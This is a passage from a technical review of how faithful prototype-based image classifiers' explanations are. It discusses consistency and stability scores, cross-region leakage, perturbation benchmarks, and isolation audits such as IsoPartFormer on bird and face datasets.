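The scores also rank the networks differently. In the *OPAL* comparison, LucidPPN has the most consistent prototypes but is well behind PIP-Net in stability. *OPAL* gives plausible reasons for both results. LucidPPN trains with part masks from PDiscoNet, which help it keep to one part. PIP-Net is pretrained on altered copies of an image, which prepares it for the noise added in the stability test.

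### What a list of body parts leaves out

Both scores need images with annotated parts. Of the five main datasets in the *OPAL* paper, only CUB has them, so most of the evidence is about birds. PartImageNet, which has outlined parts, would allow a similar test on everyday objects.

Schlinge and colleagues use some measures that don't need part labels, so they work for cars or mammals as well as birds. They slightly change a photograph's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and add noise, blur and JPEG compression. For each of the photograph's five strongest prototypes, they then measure how far the best match moves on the feature grid and how much its similarity and the prototype's rank among all prototypes change. These measures can't establish whether a match that moved still shows the same part, because it could move some distance from one of a bird's wings to the other and still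 show a wing.

These measures do detect a failure that the stability score misses, because stability depends on the location of the best match, not its strength. When the similarities fell in the JPEG experiment, a prototype could have stayed on the wing and counted as perfectly stable while the prediction changed. A prototype that always peaks in the same grid cell, whatever the photograph shows, would also count as perfectly stable.

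Consistency, as originally defined, is calculated only on photographs of the prototype's own species. This limitation matters even more for concepts, because "black bill" is supposed to mean the same thing for a crow as for a gull. A prototype could mark the bill of every crow, and so pass the test, but respond to the feet of gulls. For a network that shares prototypes between classes, consistency would need to be calculated over all the species that use each prototype.

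Like purity, both scores depend on position on the body and not on colour or texture. They are therefore reasonable evidence for "bill" in a name such as "yellow bill", but no evidence for "yellow". One could test the colour by recolouring the bill in a photograph and checking whether the similarity to the prototype falls.

### Would another run find the same prototypes?

Neither score measures reproducibility across runs, although researchers do repeat their training. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* averages its own model's results over four random seeds, and *OPAL* reports how much accuracy varies over three. These figures show that overall results are similar across runs, but not that the same prototypes recur, and the *OPAL* paper doesn't compare its prototypes between seeds. PCMNet's agreement across subsets of the data, reported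 earlier, is closer to a test of reproducibility, but it compares concept scores rather than prototypes and varies the data rather than the seed.

There is some reason to expect prototypes to differ between seeds. OPAL and its simplified version reached almost the same accuracy with prototypes of quite different quality, so the classification task evidently does little to constrain what the prototypes represent. A crow may have more distinctive features than the five that fit into its channels, and the seed could affect which ones the network learns.

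A direct test would first have to match the prototypes between runs, because their numbering is arbitrary. OPAL's five channels for a class are interchangeable, so the bill could be in channel 1 after one run and channel 4 after the next. One could match them without part labels by showing both networks the same test photographs and pairing prototypes whose best matches usually fall in the same place. If three of a crow's five prototypes could be paired with prototypes from the other run, the reproducibility for that species would be 60%.

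The 60% would need a baseline, though, because many prototypes end up on the head, so two unrelated ones may often overlap by chance. Pairing different prototypes from the *same* run would give a rough idea of how often that happens. Matching prototypes across runs would also help someone who has looked through 1,000 prototypes and named each one. Retraining the network could leave every name attached to the wrong channel, and only matching the old prototypes to the new ones would show which names can be kept.

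## Tests of whether the evidence comes from the region shown

Consistency and stability depend only on where a prototype's best match lies, not on which pixels produced the feature there. Cross-region leakage occurs when an explanation credits a region with evidence that the network drew from other regions. Researchers look for it by changing the rest of the photograph, removing the region, or giving the network only that region.

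### How distant pixels reach a patch feature

In a convolutional network, the receptive field of a feature is the set of pixels that can affect it. A 3 × 3 convolution combines each position with its neighbours, so two in a row cover 5 × 5 positions and three cover 7 × 7. Shrinking the grid between layers makes the field grow faster. Each cell of ProtoPNet's 7 × 7 grid corresponds to about 2% of the photograph, but Carmichael and colleagues report that the average receptive field is the whole image in most of the backbones tested with ProtoPNet and its descendants. The smallest average, in VGG-19, is about 70% of the image.

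Self-attention in a transformer replaces the vector at each patch with a weighted average of the vectors at all patches. Suppose an image has only a bill patch and a tail patch, and one number in each vector stands for "black tail". This number starts at 0 for the bill and 1 for the tail. If each patch puts a weight of 0.7 on itself and 0.3 on the other, the bill's number is 0.3 after one block and 0.42 after two. A real block does more than average, but the effect is similar, so a prototype that matches the bill patch can respond to the tail.

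Neither argument shows how much distant pixels matter in practice, because a feature whose receptive field covers the whole image may still depend almost entirely on the nearest pixels.

### A sharp rectangle from a coarse grid

ProtoPNet's display can also mislead, because it stretches the grid of similarities over the photograph in the same way for every backbone. Carmichael and colleagues point out that if a network swapped the rows and columns of its grid, the enlarged map would highlight the wrong place. Smooth interpolation makes it look as if each pixel has its own similarity value, when the grid has only 49 values. If a head and a tail have nearly equal top similarities, the smallest rectangle around both can cover most of the bird.

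PixPNet displays the exact receptive field of the matching feature. This is informative only if the field is small, so PixPNet uses only backbone architectures with small receptive fields.

A misleading rectangle can also make a network look worse than it is. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, show a ProtoTree explanation that seems to compare tree branches, although the match also depended on the bird. They compared the enlarged maps with two methods that trace a similarity score back to the pixels. Deleting the pixels highlighted by these methods lowered the score more than deleting those highlighted by the enlarged maps, and the pixels they highlighted lay on the bird more often. Some prototypes may therefore appear to mark the background only because the display is inaccurate.

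### Changing only what lies outside the box

If a match depends only on the displayed box, changes elsewhere shouldn't weaken it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, turned this into a test:

1. Find the prototype with the highest similarity in a test photograph and draw a box around the top 10% of its enlarged map.
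2. Search for changes to the pixels outside the box that lower the prototype's best similarity. The search takes 40 small steps.
3. Run the network on the altered photograph and compare the results.

They report four measures. Activation change is the relative fall in the best similarity, so a fall from 4 to 3 is 25%. Location change is 1 minus the ratio of the old and new boxes' overlap to the total area they cover. Rank change is the number of additional prototypes from other classes that now score higher than the original one. The fourth measure is the loss of accuracy.

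| CUB, ResNet-34 unless stated | Activation change | Location change | Rank change | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 13.5 | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-16 | 7.0% | 17.9% | 1.2 | 71.0% → 64.9% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 2.9 | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 4.5 | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 12.7 | 82.5% → 70.4% |

ProtoPool is based on ProtoPNet but shares prototypes between classes. Pixels outside the box affect all of these networks. VGG-16's accuracy still falls by six points, but Sacha and colleagues suggest that it does better than ResNet-34 because its receptive fields are narrower, which fits the explanation above.

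Activation change is hard to compare between networks because it depends on the similarity formula. Suppose a patch feature and a prototype both have length 1, and the squared distance between them grows from 0.01 to 0.1. ProtoPNet's similarity falls 48%, from 4.61 to 2.40, while cosine similarity falls less than 5%, from 0.995 to 0.95. TesNet uses a cosine-type similarity, and Sacha and colleagues found that this formula seems to explain its low activation change more than its special losses do. They interpret the low change as robustness, but some of it may only reflect the formula's scale. The attack does affect TesNet, which loses almost six points of accuracy.

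They also tried two remedies for ProtoPNet. One covers random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise. The other runs each training image through the network a second time with everything outside a prototype's box blacked out, and penalises differences between the two similarity maps. Together, the remedies cut the activation change to 1.7% and the accuracy loss to 2.5 points. The second pass alone cut the activation change to 2.9% but left an accuracy loss of 6.8 points. The random rectangles alone cut the activation change only to 5.0%, but they cut the accuracy loss to 1.6 points and raised ordinary accuracy to 78.6%. They also add almost no training time, whereas the second pass adds about 40%.

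The attack shows that outside pixels *can* change a match, but not how much they contributed to it in the original photograph. It is also a strong attack, since its limit of 0.4 per pixel value is more than 20 levels out of 255 even if it applies after the usual normalisation, compared with 8 in the attack by Hoffmann and colleagues. A network can also pass the test while relying on outside evidence. If a feature at the bill encodes the species using information from the whole bird, faint noise may not disturb it.

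### ProtoQuant's near-perfect scores

That second possibility matters for the best results on this benchmark. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) leaves a pretrained backbone unchanged and learns a codebook, a list of vectors that serve as prototypes. During training, the code nearest to each patch feature moves towards that feature. For a new image, a softmax turns the cosine similarities between each patch and all the codes into probabilities. Max pooling and a layer of non-negative class weights then work much as in PIP-Net.

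| CUB | Activation change | Location change | Rank change | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt | 6.80 | 11.72 | 0.34 | 87.9% → 86.2% |
| ProtoQuant, DeiT transformer | 0.07 | 20.30 | 0.23 | 85.2% → 84.9% |
| ProtoViT | 2.92 | 21.68 | 1.28 | 85.4% → 82.8% |
| InfoDisent, transformer | 0.11 | 0.37 | 13.66 | 83.7% → 67.2% |

ProtoQuant's predictions are very stable under this attack. Its value of 0.07 is less certain, because some entries in the table may be fractions rather than percentages. InfoDisent, another prototype network on a frozen backbone, loses 16 points of accuracy with a listed activation change of only 0.11. Changes of 11% in activation and 37% in location would fit that loss better. If ProtoQuant's value is also a fraction, it would be 7%, about the same as its ConvNeXt result. The table also repeats most of ProtoPNet's numbers in the row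 for ProtoTree, although Sacha and colleagues had reported different numbers for ProtoTree.

Janusz and colleagues compare ProtoQuant on modern backbones with ProtoPNet and its relatives on ResNet-34, and they attribute some of the noise filtering to the pretrained backbone. Comparing ProtoQuant with a plain classifier on the same frozen features would show how much the codebook adds.

In ProtoQuant, a patch feature can still carry information about the rest of the image, because the method uses an unchanged DeiT backbone in which every patch can attend to every other one. Stability also doesn't imply that the prototypes are coherent, since ProtoQuant's purity is 0.47, almost the same as ProtoPNet's 0.46.

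### Encoding each region alone

Tomczyk and colleagues measured the dependence on other regions by removing those regions altogether. Their isolation audit applies to transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of tokens, one per patch, plus a few extra tokens that summarise the image. It has two stages:

1. Take a trained classifier and encode each region in its explanation separately. The transformer receives the region's patch tokens and the summary tokens, and no others. Classify from the resulting features without changing any weights.
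2. Retrain the last blocks of the transformer and the classification layer under the same restriction.

The first stage shows how much the finished classifier relies on exchange between regions. The second stage lets the classifier learn to work without that exchange.

| CUB accuracy | Ordinary | Regions alone | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet on a transformer | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
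| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Zhijie Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

SOP (Sum-of-Parts) is a useful control because it chooses groups of patches for each image and already encodes them separately. It loses five points, while the others lose at least 32.

PDiscoFormer and ProtoPNet lose similar amounts of accuracy at first (33 and 40 points), but retraining restores 29 points for PDiscoFormer and only 12 for ProtoPNet. PDiscoFormer's parts evidently contain nearly enough information to identify the species, even though the original classifier had learned to rely on mixing. ProtoPNet's regions may be too small. Region size matters for ProtoViT, which reached 44.8% when Tomczyk and colleagues gave it the larger parts from their model. So the fall in accuracy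 reflects both the loss of leaked evidence and the difficulty of recognising a bird from the displayed regions.

### Conflation and retained evidence

A second pair of measurements uses the evidence that a classifier reports for each region. Tomczyk and colleagues record it three times: for the full image, with every other region covered, and with only the region itself covered. They then calculate

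cross-part conflation = Σ |evidence alone − evidence in the full image| / Σ |evidence in the full image|,

retained evidence = Σ |evidence with the region covered| / Σ |evidence in the full image|.

Suppose a classifier reports the following:

| | Head | Wing | Tail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Region alone | 2 | 3 | 2 | |
| Change from the full image | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
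| Region covered | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Cross-part conflation is 30% (3/10) because the head and the tail lose evidence when the other regions are hidden. Retained evidence is 70% (7/10). The classifier still assigns evidence of 3 to the head when the head itself is hidden.

On 200 CUB photographs, with the mean colour as the cover, the results were:

| | Conflation | Retained evidence |
|---|---|---|
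| ProtoPNet | 49.0% | 83.7% |
| ProtoPFormer | 33.9% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 9.8% | 82.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 42.8% | 66.0% |
| Zhijie Zhu and colleagues | 20.7% | 85.6% |
| SOP | 1.7% | 11.6% |
| IsoPartFormer with full attention | 20.4% | 86.0% |
| IsoPartFormer | 0.0% | 5.9% |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether parts can attend to each other. IsoPartFormer's remaining 5.9% must come from the covered area itself. The figure rises to 18.8% when the area is blurred instead of filled with the mean colour, which makes sense because a blurred black wing is still dark.

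A third test checks whether the explanation predicts the effect of removing a part. If an explanation gives the head a score of 5, the wing 3 and the tail 1, covering the head should harm the prediction most and covering the tail least. The rank correlation between the expected and actual order is 1 if they match and −1 if the order is reversed. IsoPartFormer reached 0.94, compared with 0.34 for PDiscoFormer, the best competitor, and 0.17 for ProtoPNet.

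SOP scored only 0.04 despite its low conflation, so separate encoding doesn't guarantee a good score on this test. One possible reason is that SOP chooses new groups for each image, and covering one group can change the others. The type of classifier also matters. In a separate comparison, a simple version of IsoPartFormer with a frozen backbone and full attention scored 0.53, more than any competitor, and isolation raised the score to 0.85.

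### How IsoPartFormer keeps parts apart

IsoPartFormer first divides the bird into six parts, each with smaller sub-parts, using DINOv2 features and no part labels. Each part then goes through the transformer with its own copy of the summary tokens and no patches from elsewhere. Tomczyk and colleagues also shift the position information so that every part appears at the centre of the grid, because its original position would still reveal something about the rest of the bird.

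Each class has one prototype for each part. The contribution of part k to class c is

contribution = s × wₖ × (cosine similarity − 1),

where wₖ is the share of the bird that the part covers and s is a learned scale. With s = 50 and a part that covers 20% of the bird, a similarity of 0.9 contributes −1 and a similarity of 0.7 contributes −3. Contributions are never positive, so the explanation shows how far each one exceeds the average for the next three classes.

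The last few blocks compute the separate pair terms by processing the two parts of each of the 15 pairs together, which doesn't change either part's own contribution. On CUB, the pair terms raised accuracy by 0.8 points overall and by 2.9 points on the quarter of photographs where single parts were most ambiguous.

Tomczyk and colleagues also replaced a part with the same part from a bird of another species. On the fine-grained datasets, the new part's evidence pointed to the donor species in 57% to 80% of cases and to the original species in at most 0.5%. A classifier that used information from outside the part could easily have kept recognising the original bird.

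The isolation guarantee holds only once the parts are fixed. The division into parts uses features of the whole image, so other regions can affect where a part's borders lie. The share wₖ also depends on the size of the rest of the bird. PGCM's masks raise a similar issue.

Isolation reduced accuracy only slightly. With the largest backbone, IsoPartFormer reached 91.9% on CUB, compared with 92.6% for the same model with full attention. The drop was larger on photographs of aircraft, at about three points. Over 11 datasets, IsoPartFormer averaged 94.3%, compared with 93.7% for the network by Zhijie Zhu and colleagues, which uses ordinary attention. With a backbone the same size as that network's, IsoPartFormer averaged 93.0%.

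### Do isolated parts help people?

Tomczyk and colleagues also ran a pilot with 33 participants, who used explanations to pick the true species from four candidates and to predict the model's answer:

| | True species | True species, model correct | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 49.0% | 38.4% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 54.0% | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
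| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 57.1% | 51.5% |

IsoPartFormer did best in every column, but the only significant difference reported is with PDiscoFormer (p = 0.02). The percentages are consistent with 99 answers per method, or three per participant. If that is right, IsoPartFormer beat Grad-CAM on the true species by three answers. ProtoViT also came close, despite the severe leakage found in the audit, so the pilot is weak evidence that people benefit from faithful explanations in particular.

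### Reading the wing from the head

None of the classifiers in the audit has named concepts. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing named concepts, because they tested whether features from one part of an object can predict the attributes of another. They divided objects into parts with PDiscoFormer and took a feature vector for each part from a frozen transformer. A linear layer then predicted attributes such as "blue wing" from each part's vector, as a simple concept layer would.

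Part specificity is the quality of the prediction from the right part's features minus the average quality from the other parts' features. If head features predict head attributes with a mean average precision of 0.40, and the features of the other parts average 0.38, part specificity is 0.02. A low value could mean that information leaks between the parts' features, but it could also mean that the attributes occur together, since a bird with a blue head often has blue wings.

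Aniraj and colleagues compared late masking with early masking to distinguish between the two explanations. Late masking encodes the whole image and then averages the features inside a part, as most part-based models do. Early masking blocks all attention between parts from the first layer onwards, so any information about the head that remains in the wing's features must come from what is visible on the wing.

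| Part specificity | CUB, late | CUB, early | CelebA, late | CelebA, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2, and MAE is a transformer trained to fill in missing patches. On the celebrity faces of CelebA, the wrong part of the face predicts an attribute almost as well as the right one under late masking, and early masking mostly prevents this. The results on the birds of CUB are less clear. Early masking raises specificity by a factor of 1.2 to 3.7 across all the backbones tested, but specificity stays low because the birds' attributes are so closely correlated. CUB, the source of most evidence about grounded concepts, is therefore a rather poor dataset for detecting this kind of leakage.

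The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, since late masking averages patch features and early masking uses a summary token. But that difference seems unlikely to produce a tenfold gap on faces.

Aniraj and colleagues then trained a two-stage model that finds the parts in one pass and encodes them separately in a second, which takes roughly twice the computation. They tested it on chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined the signs of disease. The share of cases in which the most predictive part touched the outlined area rose from 58% to 76%. But this measure counts any overlap, and the best version also learned the largest parts, which are more likely to touch an outline. A version with equally strict separation but smaller parts scored only 56%. The X-ray result is therefore weaker evidence than the result on faces.

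### How much of the collapse is leakage?

A transformer trained on whole photographs has never seen an isolated bill, so it may fail because the input is unfamiliar. Xu-Darme and colleagues limited their deletions to 2% of the image for this reason, whereas the isolation audit removes far more. The black rectangles in LCBM's deletion test raise the same doubt. Retraining partly addresses this problem, and PDiscoFormer's recovery suggests that unfamiliar input, or a classification layer adapted to mixed features, caused much of its initial fall. However, retraining changes only the last blocks, so the earlier ones still process a kind of input they were never trained on. The collapse in the first stage is therefore an upper estimate of how much the classifiers need evidence from elsewhere in the image.

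Retained evidence has a different weakness, because similarity scores may include a constant that any patch would receive. If a part scores 10 and 8 of that is the constant, covering the part leaves 8, so retained evidence is 80% without any leakage. The constant also makes conflation look too small, since it would be 20% even if the other 2 points came entirely from outside the part. ProtoViT's results fit this pattern, with conflation of 9.8% and retained evidence of 82.5% in a classifier that fails almost completely in isolation.

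A constant can't explain all the results, because IsoPartFormer retains 86.0% with full attention and the isolated version retains 5.9%, although both use the same formula. A constant also doesn't affect the accuracy results, since adding the same amount to every class doesn't change the prediction. For the other classifiers, subtracting the score of a blank patch before calculating the percentages would show whether a constant explains them.

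Tomczyk and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves, using the official code and, for retraining, keeping the better of two training procedures. This was reasonably careful, but some baselines still look poor. PDiscoFormer reached only 50.6% on aircraft with ordinary attention but 84.7% after isolation and retraining, and SOP rose from 14.6% to 64.2% on cars. Isolation removes information, so gains this large suggest that the original training went badly. The CUB baselines look much better. An independent repeat would still be valuable, particularly with ProtoPNet and PDiscoFormer on the same backbone.

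The audit doesn't cover any concept bottleneck model with named concepts, so its percentages can't be applied with confidence to ProtoCBM, SPANet or LCBM. SPANet's transformer version would be the easiest to audit, because one could encode only the patches around its best match for "black nape" and check whether the tag and predicted species stay the same. ProtoCBM and LCBM would need a different procedure when they use convolutional backbones, which have no tokens to remove. DCBM has no region to isolate at test time, and PGCM already encodes face parts separately.

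Retraining a named concept under isolation would also require the right labels. With CUB's voted labels, a network could learn to infer "striped wing" from the bill and still have zero conflation, because all its evidence would come from one region. An audit of named concepts must therefore check whether the isolated region is the one in the concept's name, and score the network's answers against what is visible in each photograph.
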